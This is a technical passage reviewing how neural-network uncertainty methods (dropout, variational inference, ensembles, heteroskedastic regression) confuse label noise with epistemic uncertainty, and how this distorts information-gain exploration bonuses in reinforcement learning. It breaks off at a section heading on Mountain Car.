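A Bayesian neural network is often flexible enough to represent the noise in its data, but it may still label some of that noise as epistemic uncertainty. Its exact posterior can't be computed, so the spread of its predictions depends partly on the approximations used. The entropy decomposition treats all disagreement between sampled networks as lack of knowledge, including disagreement caused by those approximations. Some approximations cause the opposite error, where epistemic uncertainty is labeled as noise.

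Suppose the label is a fair coin flip, and two networks drawn from the approximate posterior give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which is correct and has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits count as epistemic uncertainty. If both networks had predicted 0.5, the average and the total uncertainty would be the same, but the epistemic part would be zero.

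Both pairs make the same averaged prediction, so we can't tell from the total which split is right. Repeated labels for the same input could tell us. Ten heads and ten tails, for example, are about 27,000 times as probable under a heads probability of 0.5 as under either 0.9 or 0.1. But a network that classifies images or predicts the next state of an environment rarely receives exactly the same input twice. With one label per input, scatter in the labels may be noise or an intricate pattern, as with the rough function in the box.

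If a model could only choose between heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, exact updating on a fair coin's flips would make its beliefs wander between the two. But most networks can predict 0.5, so when they mislabel noise as ignorance, the cause is usually the approximate posterior, the likelihood or the training.

### Dropout at a fixed rate

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step, so that the network does not rely on any one of them. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that training this way approximates Bayesian inference. A user can then leave dropout on after training, run the network several times on the same input and treat the spread of the answers as model uncertainty. The method became popular because it needs no extra networks.

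Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the dataset does not change this spread, so a network trained on a thousand copies of its data is exactly as unsure as one trained on a single copy. They admit that the result is "somewhat contrived", but it exposes a real weakness in dropout, whose rate does not depend on the data.

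A thermometer model with a single weight w shows the problem. It predicts w with probability k, when dropout keeps the weight, and 0 otherwise.

1. The average squared error is k × average of (y − w)² + (1 − k) × average of y².
2. Only the first term depends on w, and it is smallest when w equals the average reading m.
3. The trained model therefore predicts m with probability k and 0 with probability 1 − k.
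4. The variance of its predictions is k(1 − k)m².

The result does not depend on the number of readings or the noise. If the prediction is the sum of many weights, each with its own dropout, the same calculation gives a smaller spread, but it still does not shrink with more readings. The table assumes a temperature of 20 degrees, readings that scatter by 2 degrees and k = 0.5.

| Readings | Correct standard deviation of the estimate (degrees) | Dropout, 1 weight | Dropout, 100 weights |
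|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 100,000 | 0.0063 | 10 | 1.98 |

With 100 weights, the expected gain from another reading stays at about 0.34 nats, roughly what an agent with a correct model expects from its second reading. Fixed-rate dropout inflates epistemic uncertainty and keeps the bonus from falling to zero. The spread in predictions also depends on the size of the weights, so it would almost vanish at a temperature near 0 degrees, even though the thermometer is just as noisy there.

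Osband and colleagues note that learning the dropout rate during training improves the approximation in the long run, but without any guarantee of how fast. In the thermometer example, squared error alone would push k to 1 immediately and leave no spread even after one reading. A learned rate therefore needs another term in the loss that favours dropout and loses influence as data accumulate.

Osband and colleagues also warn against treating the output of distributional reinforcement learning as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. This method trains a network to output the whole distribution of future rewards instead of the average. After many coin flips, half of them heads, a Bayesian posterior over the coin's bias concentrates around 0.5, but the learned distribution puts half its probability on 0 (tails) and half on 1 (heads). An agent that treated this distribution as its belief about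 the bias would count the full bit of randomness as epistemic, however many flips it had seen.

### Beliefs too wide in one direction and too narrow in another

Variational inference replaces the true posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, often independent Gaussians for all the weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that takes far more computation, can provide a reference. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, comparisons with it confirm that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from the true posterior.

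The same model can make the error in either direction. Suppose an agent represents the temperature of a room as the sum of 100 weights, each with a prior variance of 100, and has taken 1,000 readings with a noise variance of 1. The readings determine the sum, but not how it divides among the weights. The weights are correlated in the exact posterior because one can be higher only if others are lower.

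Independent Gaussians cannot represent this. The best fit gives each weight the variance it would have if all the others were known, which is about 1/1,000. The variance of the sum is then 100/1,000 instead of 1/1,000, and the expected gain from another reading is 0.048 nats instead of 0.0005. The excess fades at the normal rate once the readings far outnumber the weights. *VIME* (Houthooft et al.) also uses independent Gaussians. If the agent computed realised gain with one update from such a belief, the result would average about 0.041 nats in this example, more than 80 times the correct figure.

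Suppose the temperature of a second room depends on the difference between two of the weights. The earlier readings did not measure that difference, so its exact posterior variance is still 200, and a first reading in the second room should yield 2.65 nats. The approximation gives the difference a variance of 0.002, so the agent expects to gain 0.001 nats. It would therefore overvalue the first room and ignore the second.

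Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, measured a distortion of this type. They trained one text classifier on 20 newsgroups, then estimated the spread of its weights from posts in one of four topic groups at a time, and from all the data as a reference. Once scaled to a common average, each single-topic estimate put uncertainty about its own topic at 0.28 to 0.66 times the reference level, and two of the four put uncertainty about another topic at 1.88 times. The classifier was the same throughout, so the false differences in ignorance came entirely from how they estimated the spread.

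Training can also erase uncertainty. If an agent is unsure how valuable state B is, and state A always leads to B without reward, it should be equally unsure about A. Many methods treat the values of A and B as independent random variables X and Y, and fit the distribution of X by minimising the average of (X − Y)². That average equals the squared difference of the means plus the variances of X and Y, so it is smallest when X has no variance. Osband and colleagues show that the agent therefore ends up with no uncertainty about A.

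### Labels that are cleaner than the likelihood assumes

The designer can set the variance of a Gaussian noise model. Classifiers usually use a softmax, which turns a network's scores into class probabilities and has no equivalent setting for noise. The amount of label noise in the model instead depends indirectly on the prior over the network's weights and on training. Aitchison (2021) and Kapoor and colleagues (2022) argue that this approach overstates the label noise in standard image datasets.

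One reason is that the usual softmax likelihood ignores how datasets are curated. Suppose a dataset keeps an image only when three annotators independently give it the same label. With two classes and a uniform prior over the probability p that an annotator gives that label, the three answers should produce a posterior density of 4p³. The softmax likelihood treats the label as one answer, which produces 2p. The expected information gain from asking another annotator is then 0.137 nats, compared with 0.084 when all three answers are counted, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty is 63% too large.

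Practitioners sometimes compensate by counting each label several times, which narrows the posterior. This is reasonable for curated labels but backfires when the labels really are random. If a network counts each flip of a coin three times, its posterior variance is a third of what it should be. After 1,000 flips, its expected gain from the next flip is about 0.00017 nats instead of 0.0005, so an exploration bonus based on expected gain is too small. Realised gain averages about 0.0015 nats, as it would for a thermometer with an inflation factor of 3, so a bonus based on realised gain is too large.

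### When a network calls its own errors noise

Many regression networks output both a mean μ and a noise variance σ² for each input, which lets them represent heteroskedastic noise. Training minimises the Gaussian log-loss, which is, up to a constant:

loss = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Training moves μ in proportion to minus the gradient of the loss with respect to μ:

−∂loss/∂μ = (y − μ) / σ²

The gradient for σ² is zero when σ² equals the average squared error, whether the error comes from noise or from a poor fit. Suppose two regions have no noise, and the network's mean is off by 3 in one and by 0.1 in the other. The variances then settle at 9 and 0.01. The size of the gradient for the mean is the error divided by the variance, which is 0.33 in the first region and 10 in the second. The region with the larger error therefore gets a correction 30 times weaker.

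Seitzer and colleagues (2022) found that the network keeps improving where it already fits well and assigns high noise to the region it fits badly. This understates epistemic uncertainty. If two sampled networks predict means of 1 and −1 in that region, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is only about 0.05 nats when the noise variance is 9, but 0.69 nats when it is 0.01. An agent rewarded for expected information gain could therefore leave a region where it still has almost everything to learn.

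The same loss can make noise look like ignorance. If a network is flexible enough to pass through every noisy training point, its training errors and σ² shrink to zero. Networks trained on different samples of the noise then make different predictions with great confidence, and the decomposition counts almost all of their disagreement as epistemic.

Noise estimates are also least reliable in regions an agent has not yet learned, which is where it most needs them when exploring. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) in which the estimated noise was unreliable on inputs unlike the training data, particularly in regression.

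### How closely the two estimates track each other

The decomposition does not seem to separate the two kinds of uncertainty well, because its aleatoric and epistemic estimates tend to rank inputs in a similar order. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared the two rankings on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on the smaller CIFAR-10. They tested 12 methods that produce a distribution over predictions, which the entropy formula can split. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12, where 1 means an identical ranking. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of them.

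Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and so networks learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of just 0.15 between two estimators from different methods: a measure of distance from the training data, which worked well for detecting corrupted images, and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier. So the photographs alone do not explain the strong correlations.

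Even with a correct posterior, the softmax may explain part of the remaining correlation. Suppose a two-class network's score has the same small posterior variance v for every image. If the predicted probability is p, the expected information gain from a label is about ½ v p(1 − p). This is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99, so the epistemic estimate rises with the label noise even though the variance of the score is constant.

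The benchmark shows that estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are entangled, but not whether the epistemic estimate is too high or too low. An epistemic estimate that was always one hundredth of the aleatoric one would still correlate perfectly with it. The benchmark also doesn't track how the estimates change as data accumulate, so it cannot show whether an exploration bonus levels off above zero. The main implication for exploration is that an agent that ranks places by estimated epistemic uncertainty may be ranking them largely by noise.

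### Questions with several right answers

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) measured the epistemic error of language models directly. They built two sets of questions that each have several correct answers, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" To estimate how probable each answer should be, they counted how often Wikipedia mentions it together with the question's key terms. For the fire triangle, the counts gave 36% for fuel, 35% for heat and 29% for oxygen. A model's true epistemic error was then the KL divergence from these probabilities to the model's own.

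The experiment used six versions of three language models and combined the three into an ensemble. The score was the probability that an uncertainty estimate correctly ranks two questions by true error, so 0.5 is chance. The table compares mutual information, the epistemic part of the decomposition, with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies.

| Questions | Mutual information | Semantic entropy |
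|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one correct answer each | 0.85–0.87 | 0.73–0.91 |
| MAQA*, several correct answers | 0.50–0.51 | 0.52–0.59 |
| AmbigQA*, several correct answers | 0.58–0.60 | 0.57–0.67 |

The theory in the same paper explains the drop. When there is only one right answer, the true error is minus the logarithm of the probability that the averaged prediction assigns to the right answer. An averaged prediction with high entropy gives no answer a high probability, so its error must be large. Mutual information cannot exceed that entropy, so high mutual information also guarantees a large error. This guarantee no longer holds when there are several right answers.

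The two networks that predict 0.9 and 0.1 have an average prediction of 0.5 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.53 bits. If the correct label is always heads, the average has an error of 1 bit, and the epistemic uncertainty is a useful warning. But if the label is a fair coin flip, the average has no error. Tomov and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every member of an ensemble is certain of a different answer, and all the answers are equally likely to be correct. Mutual information is then at its maximum, even though the averaged prediction is perfect.

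That is inflated epistemic uncertainty, but the experiment also found low estimates for questions the models got badly wrong. Ranking worsened as ambiguity increased, and for the most ambiguous questions several estimates were higher when the true error was lower. Networks trained to predict the error from a model's internal activations did not solve the problem, scoring at most 0.65 on MAQA* and 0.62 on AmbigQA*.

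It is unclear how far this applies to agents that explore. Wikipedia counts are only a proxy for the right probabilities, and nobody has shown that language models would approach them with unlimited data, although Tomov and colleagues got similar answer distributions from other text collections. Three separately built language models are a crude substitute for samples from one posterior. The models also did not learn from any of the questions, so the test can't show whether false epistemic uncertainty would have shrunk with more data.

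### Confident networks and epistemic collapse

Epistemic uncertainty can also look too small because the networks are large. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues trained image classifiers with about 4 to 41 million weights and set aside three classes of images as unfamiliar test cases. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%, a decline researchers call epistemic collapse. Part of the decline may be genuine, since the larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting the unfamiliar images. But other studies the paper cites found very low epistemic uncertainty in large networks even when training data were scarce.

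One cause is the small number of networks in an ensemble. Suppose ten networks give one of two classes an average probability of 0.999. The epistemic part is largest when nine networks are completely certain and the tenth, with a prediction of 0.99, accounts for all the doubt:

1. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.0079 nats.
2. The tenth network's prediction has an entropy of 0.056 nats and the others have none, so the average is 0.0056.
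3. The epistemic part is the difference, 0.0023 nats, or 29% of the total.

No other combination of ten predictions with that average gives a higher epistemic share. At an average of 0.9999, the limit drops to 23%. Using more networks raises the limit, to 59% for 100 networks with an average of 0.999. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so they reach this limit more often.

Christensen and colleagues show that the restriction matters only when the average entropy of the individual predictions is at most ln 2 divided by the number of networks, which is 0.069 nats for ten networks. They prove the shape of the boundary for two classes and conjecture it for more than two. They do not claim that the restriction is the only cause of collapse. Kirsch (2025) offers another hypothesis, that a large network behaves like many small ones averaged together, which leaves less disagreement between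 separately trained copies.

An exploration bonus based on such an ensemble could shrink just because its designers chose larger networks. The agent would then stop exploring too early, whereas with fixed-rate dropout it could continue forever.

### Which number should count as ignorance?

Some critics object to mutual information itself as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues (2023) proposed properties that such a measure should have, and found that mutual information lacks some of them. They propose that the measure should be highest under complete ignorance. But a uniform belief about a coin's bias, which represents complete ignorance, gives only 0.28 bits, while a belief split evenly between "always heads" and "always tails" gives 1 bit. They also propose that shifting a belief without changing its shape should not change the measure. But two networks that predict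 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.029 bits, while two that predict 0.8 and 1.0 give 0.108 bits, even though the gap between the predictions is the same.

In their summary of this work, Grünefeld and colleagues list a third failure, that mutual information need not rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean. This cannot be true of mutual information as defined here, because entropy is concave. Spreading the predictions around a fixed mean lowers their average entropy and leaves the total entropy unchanged, so the mutual information, which is the difference between the two, can only grow.

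Defenders of the split have proposed other ways to measure its parts. Grünefeld and colleagues use the variance of the predicted probabilities, which removes the dependence on location. Hofman and colleagues derive a family of measures from proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probabilities. Under the squared-error rule, the networks that predict 0.9 and 0.1 have a total uncertainty of 0.25, of which 0.16 is epistemic. That is 64%, compared with 53% under the entropy rule, so both rules class most of the uncertainty as epistemic even though the label is a coin flip. The variance is still three times as high for the split belief about the coin as for the uniform one.

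For an agent deciding what to observe next, the ranking by mutual information makes sense. If a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, one flip shows which and yields a full bit. The uniform belief leaves more to learn eventually, but a single flip reveals little of it. Kirchhof and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two schools of thought, one that measures uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree and another that measures it by how many remain. By the second measure, the split belief has close to minimal uncertainty because only two hypotheses are left.

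Kirchhof and colleagues cite such conflicts to argue that dividing uncertainty into two kinds is too limited for language-model agents that converse with people. The uncertainty from an ambiguous question is irreducible if the model has to answer at once, but the model can reduce it if it is able to ask what the user meant. Bickford Smith and colleagues also question whether the two standard terms describe what people use them for.

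*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decomposition helped find informative data points when the noise varied with the input or had two peaks. The decomposition can therefore work under difficult noise when the model can represent that noise. This is consistent with the benchmark failures, because a method may choose useful points in one task and still mix up the two kinds of uncertainty in another. Hofman and colleagues accept part of the criticism and suggest representing ignorance by a set of probability distributions, because a uniform distribution is the same whether we know nothing or know that all outcomes are equally likely. They concede that nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory way to split the uncertainty in such sets into the two kinds.

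The disagreement matters most in practice when the model is too simple. Suppose y equals x² exactly, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an agent can fit only straight lines. The best line is flat, at y = 1/3, and leaves an average squared error of 0.089, although nothing is random. One school calls this error aleatoric, because no amount of data will help a straight line. Another calls it epistemic, because a curve would remove it. An agent that follows the first school will move on without learning the pattern. If it follows the second without changing its model, it will keep receiving a bonus for an error it cannot reduce.

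## When does disagreement between ensemble members fail to fade?

Noise can keep ensemble members disagreeing if training keeps giving them different random outcomes, or if they memorise those outcomes instead of averaging them. Disagreement fades if training brings all the members to the same prediction, even a poor one. For example, straight lines fitted to y = x² all settle on the same flat line, so an agent rewarded for disagreement gets no lasting bonus, even though the error remains.

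Ensemble members start from different random weights, so their predictions differ where they have no data. Pathak and colleagues argue that, with enough data, all members should come to predict the average outcome. Disagreement would then fade without any estimate of the noise, but only if every member reaches that average.

### Three ways to turn disagreement into a bonus

Pathak and colleagues use the variance of their five networks' predicted means as the bonus. The agent can compute this bonus before acting, because the formula does not involve the actual next state. The formula also has no term for noise variance.

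*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) presents MAX, a method that compares the whole distributions predicted by ensemble members. In discrete environments, MAX uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In continuous ones, 32 networks each predict a mean and a variance. The Shannon entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula, so MAX replaces it in the divergence with Rényi entropy, which has one. If the members predict similar means and the same noise variance, both divergences are roughly half the ratio of the variance of the means to the noise variance, so MAX measures disagreement relative to the noise.

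Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, works inside a world model. Five small networks take the model's latent state and an action, and predict a 1,024-number embedding of the next image. The bonus is the variance of these predictions multiplied by 10,000.

Sekar and colleagues derive this bonus from expected information gain. They assume a fixed noise variance, so the average entropy of the individual predictions is the same everywhere and only the total entropy matters. They then replace the total entropy with the variance of the means, which is easier to compute. They say that where the true noise varies, the method still measures information gain about the mean. But the bonus ranks states correctly by that gain only if the noise does not affect how far apart the means are, and noise usually does affect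 this.

### Members that learn from different samples

Suppose outcomes in some state scatter with variance V, and each member averages n of them.

1. If the members have independent samples, each average misses the true mean by an error with variance V/n.
2. The errors are independent, so the expected variance between the members is also V/n.
3. If the members instead use bootstrap resamples of the same n outcomes, their averages scatter around the shared average, again with a variance of about V/n.

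Disagreement fades in noisy states too, but it starts from a higher level. After 100 visits, it is 0.25 in a state with a noise variance of 25 and 0.01 in a state with a noise variance of 1. It takes 2,500 visits to fall to 0.01 in the noisier state. But the information gain about the mean after 100 visits is 0.0050 nats in both states if it is calculated with the correct noise variance for each.

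Dividing by an assumed noise variance brings back the inflation factor R. The disagreement becomes R/n, and the expected gain that the agent computes from it is

expected gain = ½ ln( 1 + R/n )

For R = 25 and n = 100, the expected gain is 0.112 nats instead of 0.0050. With the exact posterior for a single thermometer, the assumed variance cancelled out of the expected gain. It doesn't cancel here because the ensemble's width comes from the real scatter of the data. Looking ahead therefore no longer protects the agent from assuming the wrong noise level.

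Using one noise variance for all states does not solve this if the noise differs between them. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, keep Plan2Explore's ensemble but estimate a single noise variance from the errors on the training data. Their reward is the logarithm of the sum of the disagreement and this variance, after subtracting disagreement that earlier steps of the planned route would already resolve. Without that subtraction, and for a single predicted quantity, the reward exceeds its minimum by ln(1 + disagreement/noise variance). The minimum is the same everywhere, so it does not affect the choice between states. In the two rooms with noise variances of 25 and 1, the pooled estimate is 13. After 100 visits to each, the excess is 0.019 in the noisy room and 0.0008 in the quiet one, so the ratio is still about 25.

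MAX can avoid the problem because each member predicts a variance for each state. For a coin, the divergence between members that each average n independent samples is about 1/(2n), whatever the bias. In their continuous experiments, however, Shyam and colleagues moved every predicted variance nine tenths of the way towards a common upper bound before computing the bonus, because they worried that the agent would waste effort matching tiny variances in a nearly deterministic environment. If the upper bound is 100, noise variances of 25 and 1 become 92.5 and 90.1. After equal numbers of visits, the bonus for disagreement about the mean is then 24 times as large in the noisier state, almost as if MAX had assumed the same noise variance in every state.

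### The floor left by a constant step size

Neural networks do not usually compute averages over all their data. They learn by small corrections, often of a constant relative size. Suppose a member moves its prediction w by a fraction a of the distance to each new outcome y:

new w = w + a (y − w)

1. The error of the new prediction is (1 − a) times the old error plus a times the noise in y.
2. If the old error has variance u, the new one has variance (1 − a)² u + a² V.
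3. The variance stops changing when u = a² V / (1 − (1 − a)²), which simplifies to a V / (2 − a).

Members that draw their samples independently have independent errors, so in the long run

disagreement = V × a / (2 − a)

| Step size a | Disagreement at V = 1 | Disagreement at V = 25 | Outcomes per member that give the same spread in ordinary averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 1.32 | 19 |
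| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.126 | 199 |
| 0.001 | 0.00050 | 0.0125 | 1,999 |

This is a bonus floor proportional to the noise. At a = 0.1, an agent that knows the noise variance expects to gain about 0.026 nats of information from every visit, indefinitely. If it underestimates the variance by a factor of 25, it expects 0.42 nats. If each correction averages a batch of 16 independent outcomes from the same state, the raw disagreement falls 16-fold but still has a floor. Multiplying the bonus by a large constant, as Plan2Explore does, also multiplies the floor, which matters if the agent must weigh the bonus against a task reward.

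The same behaviour appears in more general models. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2017) studies training on a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum. With a constant step size, the parameters keep oscillating instead of converging to a point, by an amount roughly proportional to the square root of the step size. This matches the formula above, which gives a standard deviation close to √(aV/2) for small a. *Coupling-based Convergence Diagnostic and Stepsize Scheme for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that the influence of the starting weights decays exponentially, while the noise in the corrections determines the error that remains.

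The floor on disagreement disappears if the members receive the same samples in the same order. Subtracting one member's update from another's cancels y, so the difference between them is multiplied by 1 − a at every step. At a = 0.1, it halves about every 6.6 steps. *Convergence and concentration properties of constant step-size SGD through Markov chains* (2023) gives the intuition for a wider class of models, which is that two runs from different starting points join even before they converge if the noise behaves similarly along both runs and the step size is small enough.

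But members that agree in this way can still be wrong, even as the bonus goes to zero. With a = 0.1 and V = 1, their common prediction keeps fluctuating around the true average with a standard deviation of 0.23.

### Members that memorise noise

In a continuous state space, an agent may never visit exactly the same state twice, so a flexible network can fit every noisy outcome it has stored without averaging any of them. To see how this affects disagreement, consider an extreme case in which each member predicts the outcome recorded at the nearest state in its own bootstrap resample, and the true average outcome barely changes between neighbouring states.

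1. A large resample leaves out any given state with probability q = 0.37. Two members therefore use the same outcome with probability (1 − q)/(1 + q), or 46%.
2. In the other 54% of cases they use different outcomes, and the difference between two independent outcomes has variance 2V.
3. The variance between members is half their average squared difference, which is 0.54 V.

The floor stays the same however many data points there are, because more data only bring the memorised outcomes closer together. It is about ten times as high as the floor from a step size of 0.1.

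Ensemble members trained on the same full dataset may still disagree. They agree at the stored states but may interpolate differently between them. If each member's prediction jumps from one outcome to the next at a random place between two neighbouring states, their disagreement averages V/3 over that gap. If the members also predict variances, memorising inflates the divergence too. With M members, the divergence cannot exceed ln M (3.5 nats for 32 members), because an observation can at most reveal which member is right.

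Real networks are smoother than this. If a network averages over a neighbourhood that contains more and more data points, the noise cancels and disagreement fades. Exact repeats of a state also force a network to average.

### Randomness in training as a stand-in for missing data

Many ensembles do not use bootstrap resamples. A standard deep ensemble trains every member on the full dataset and varies only the seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) examines what such an ensemble measures.

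For a well-specified classifier, expected information gain provably falls in proportion to 1/n. For a coin, the formula gives 1/(2n) nats, the benchmark used earlier. A bootstrap estimates the same quantity by retraining the classifier on many randomly reweighted versions of the data and applying the entropy formula to the results. This estimate provably gives the same answer in the limit. For networks, the bootstrap estimate can be split into a part that comes from reweighting the data and a part that comes from the seed.

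In four tasks with images and text, the reweighting part averaged 0.21 to 0.55 times the size of the seed part. Standard deep ensembles gave estimates 0.83 to 0.94 times the size of the seed part and ranked the inputs in much the same order. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is correct in the limit. They cite a 2025 study by Jiménez and colleagues that found a similar pattern in regression.

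This result offers limited reassurance for an exploration bonus, because the proof assumes that training finds the single best parameter setting for each reweighted dataset. Under that assumption, the seed part would be zero. In practice the seed part dominates, and the guaranteed 1/n decline does not apply to it. Jain and Bates acknowledge that their assumptions of a correct model and identifiable parameters are doubtful for deep networks. They also suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. A larger ensemble makes the averaged prediction more stable, but it does not change the typical spread between members, so the bonus stays the same.

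Anchored ensembling brings the spread closer to a Bayesian posterior. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, draw a different set of weights from the prior for each member and add a penalty that pulls the member towards it. For the thermometer, with a prior variance v and an exact posterior variance P, the variance between the members is

disagreement = P² / v

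With a prior variance v of 100, a noise variance of 1 and ten readings, the posterior variance P is 0.1, but the disagreement between ensemble members is only 0.0001. The disagreement falls as 1/n² instead of 1/n, where n is the number of readings, so the bonus fades too fast. Pearce and colleagues prove that this method generally understates the posterior variance. The method is exact for parameters that the data do not affect and for certain perfectly correlated ones, and they argue that networks partly meet these conditions.

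The penalty also contains an assumed noise variance. Underestimating it weakens each member's pull towards its own anchor, so the members agree more. With many readings, a 25-fold underestimate makes the disagreement about 625 times smaller. The same error that inflates a bootstrapped bonus can therefore shrink an anchored one.

### When no single answer fits best

Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) prove in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* that disagreement between predicted distributions vanishes with enough data if the model can represent the true process and its parameters converge to the correct values. The first condition is not always necessary. If outcomes are −1 or 1 with equal probability, Gaussian members cannot represent the two peaks, but they can still all settle on the same mean of 0 and variance of 1.

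Ensemble members can keep disagreeing when several wrong answers fit equally well. Suppose each member must predict heads for the fair coin with probability 0.2 or 0.8, whichever fits its own bootstrap resample better. After n flips, the gap between heads and tails is typically about √n. Resampling also changes this gap by about √n, so some resamples favour heads and others tails, however large n is. In the limit, the share of members that choose 0.8 is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

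For this wrong model, a large ensemble gives an expected gain of 0.19 bits per flip, averaged over these shares, and this does not fall with more data. Over 10,000 flips the total is about 1,900 bits. The exact posterior's average gain fades with more data, and its total over the same flips is 65 bits. The exact posterior becomes nearly certain when one side leads by even a few dozen flips, whereas the ensemble becomes nearly unanimous only when the lead is large compared with √n.

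### Which of these happen in common practice

Pathak and colleagues use bootstrapping, which makes disagreement between ensemble members depend on the noise even when training works perfectly. This effect is well understood, and it fades when no other cause is present.

The conditions for a constant-step floor are also common. Sekar and colleagues keep training their ensemble on one growing dataset and describe the members as seeing the data in different orders. Joseph and colleagues use the same protocol. The floor can remain even when members share a replay buffer, the store of past transitions from which they learn, because recent batches push the members in different directions if each draws its own. When all members receive the same batches, the pushes largely cancel out of their disagreement. The floor is certain for the simple model above, but its size in a deep network is uncertain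 because the network has many minima and correcting its prediction for one state also changes its predictions for others.

Retraining from scratch stops old errors from accumulating. Shyam and colleagues, in their continuous experiments, retrained every member for 50 passes through the data after every 25 steps of exploration. Stopping early limits memorisation, but it can leave traces of the starting weights. With a = 0.01 and 50 corrections, 37% of the initial variance between members remains. This leftover variance is the same in quiet and noisy states, so it isn't noise mistaken for something learnable, and it shrinks if the number of corrections grows with the data.

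A smaller MAX experiment provides the closest evidence that noise causes disagreement in practice. The agent explored a chain of states, and in one of them it was equally likely to stay or move to the next state, whatever it did. Three networks learned from the same transitions without bootstrapping, yet they disagreed about this state enough to slow exploration. Shyam and colleagues explain that different outcomes for the same input made the networks sensitive to the samples they had seen. The agent still explored the chain, so the experiment shows that noise can cause temporary disagreement, but not that any of it remains permanently.

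Ensembles used for exploration could in theory keep disagreeing because their members memorise noise. Replay makes this easier, because a network may see the same stored outcome many times, while early stopping and limited network size make it harder. In a test by Pathak and colleagues with handwritten digits, disagreement on test images fell almost to zero even where the next image was random, so those networks did not memorise enough noise to sustain much disagreement.

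## What have experiments with exploring agents shown?

In most experiments that recorded ensemble disagreement or expected information gain, the exploration bonus faded even where outcomes were random. Noise still reduced how much of the environment agents explored, sometimes severely, and in one multi-agent task it came to account for most of the disagreement. It's unclear how much a wrong noise model contributed to these problems, because none of the experiments below tested otherwise identical agents with right and wrong noise models.

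### Random digits and a television

Pathak and colleagues first tested disagreement under noise on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each trial lasted one step. A 0 was followed by another image of a 0, and a 1 by an image of a random digit from 2 to 9. Five networks learned to predict the next image's features, which came from a digit classifier. With enough transitions, the networks' disagreement fell almost to zero for both starting digits, while a bonus for prediction error stayed higher for 1s than for 0s.

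The disagreement bonus did fade, but the test makes this easy. Every image of a 1 has the same average outcome, so the networks can learn that average once and apply it to all the 1s. The starting image is also random, so the agent can't keep going back to the 1s as it could to a TV.

Pathak and colleagues' second test does have a TV, in the maze from Burda and colleagues' noisy-TV experiment. Disagreement and prediction error performed similarly without the TV, and disagreement performed better with it. The test measured success at the task, not the size of the bonus, so it doesn't show whether disagreement about the pictures faded or persisted at a level too weak to hold the agent.

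They also made Atari games less predictable by repeating the previous action half the time instead of carrying out the new one. The ensemble outperformed prediction error, although it started more slowly in Pong. A version that used dropout to measure disagreement did worse than the ensemble, and the paper suggests that dropout may not estimate uncertainty well. One possible explanation is that the bonus never fades, because the spread of predictions need not shrink as data accumulate when the dropout rate is fixed. Game scores can't confirm this, because an agent that explores too little can also score badly.

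### How long random digits keep a bonus up

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) repeated the digit test with three other bonuses. Learning progress rewards a drop in the model's prediction error. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent subtracts a learned estimate of the noise from its prediction error. The third rewards states far from those in the agent's recent memory. In this version, a 0 leads to exactly the same image, and a 1 again leads to a random digit from 2 to 9. The results are averages over five runs of 600 training steps.

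Learning progress reached zero for both digits after about 150 steps. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent's bonus took about 400 steps to do so, and until then it differed between the two digits, so an agent would have favoured the random transitions for a while. The memory-based bonus was still higher for the random transitions at the end of the run.

The Aleatoric Mapping Agent's bonus was slow to fade. This agent starts with a poor estimate of the noise and has to learn a better one, so the delay roughly indicates how long a wrong but correctable noise model can matter. The comparison with learning progress is less informative, because a learning-progress bonus also falls to zero when a network stops improving before it has learned everything. Reaching zero sooner therefore doesn't prove that the network learned sooner. Hou and colleagues did not include an ensemble in this test.

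### A noise button in Mountain Car

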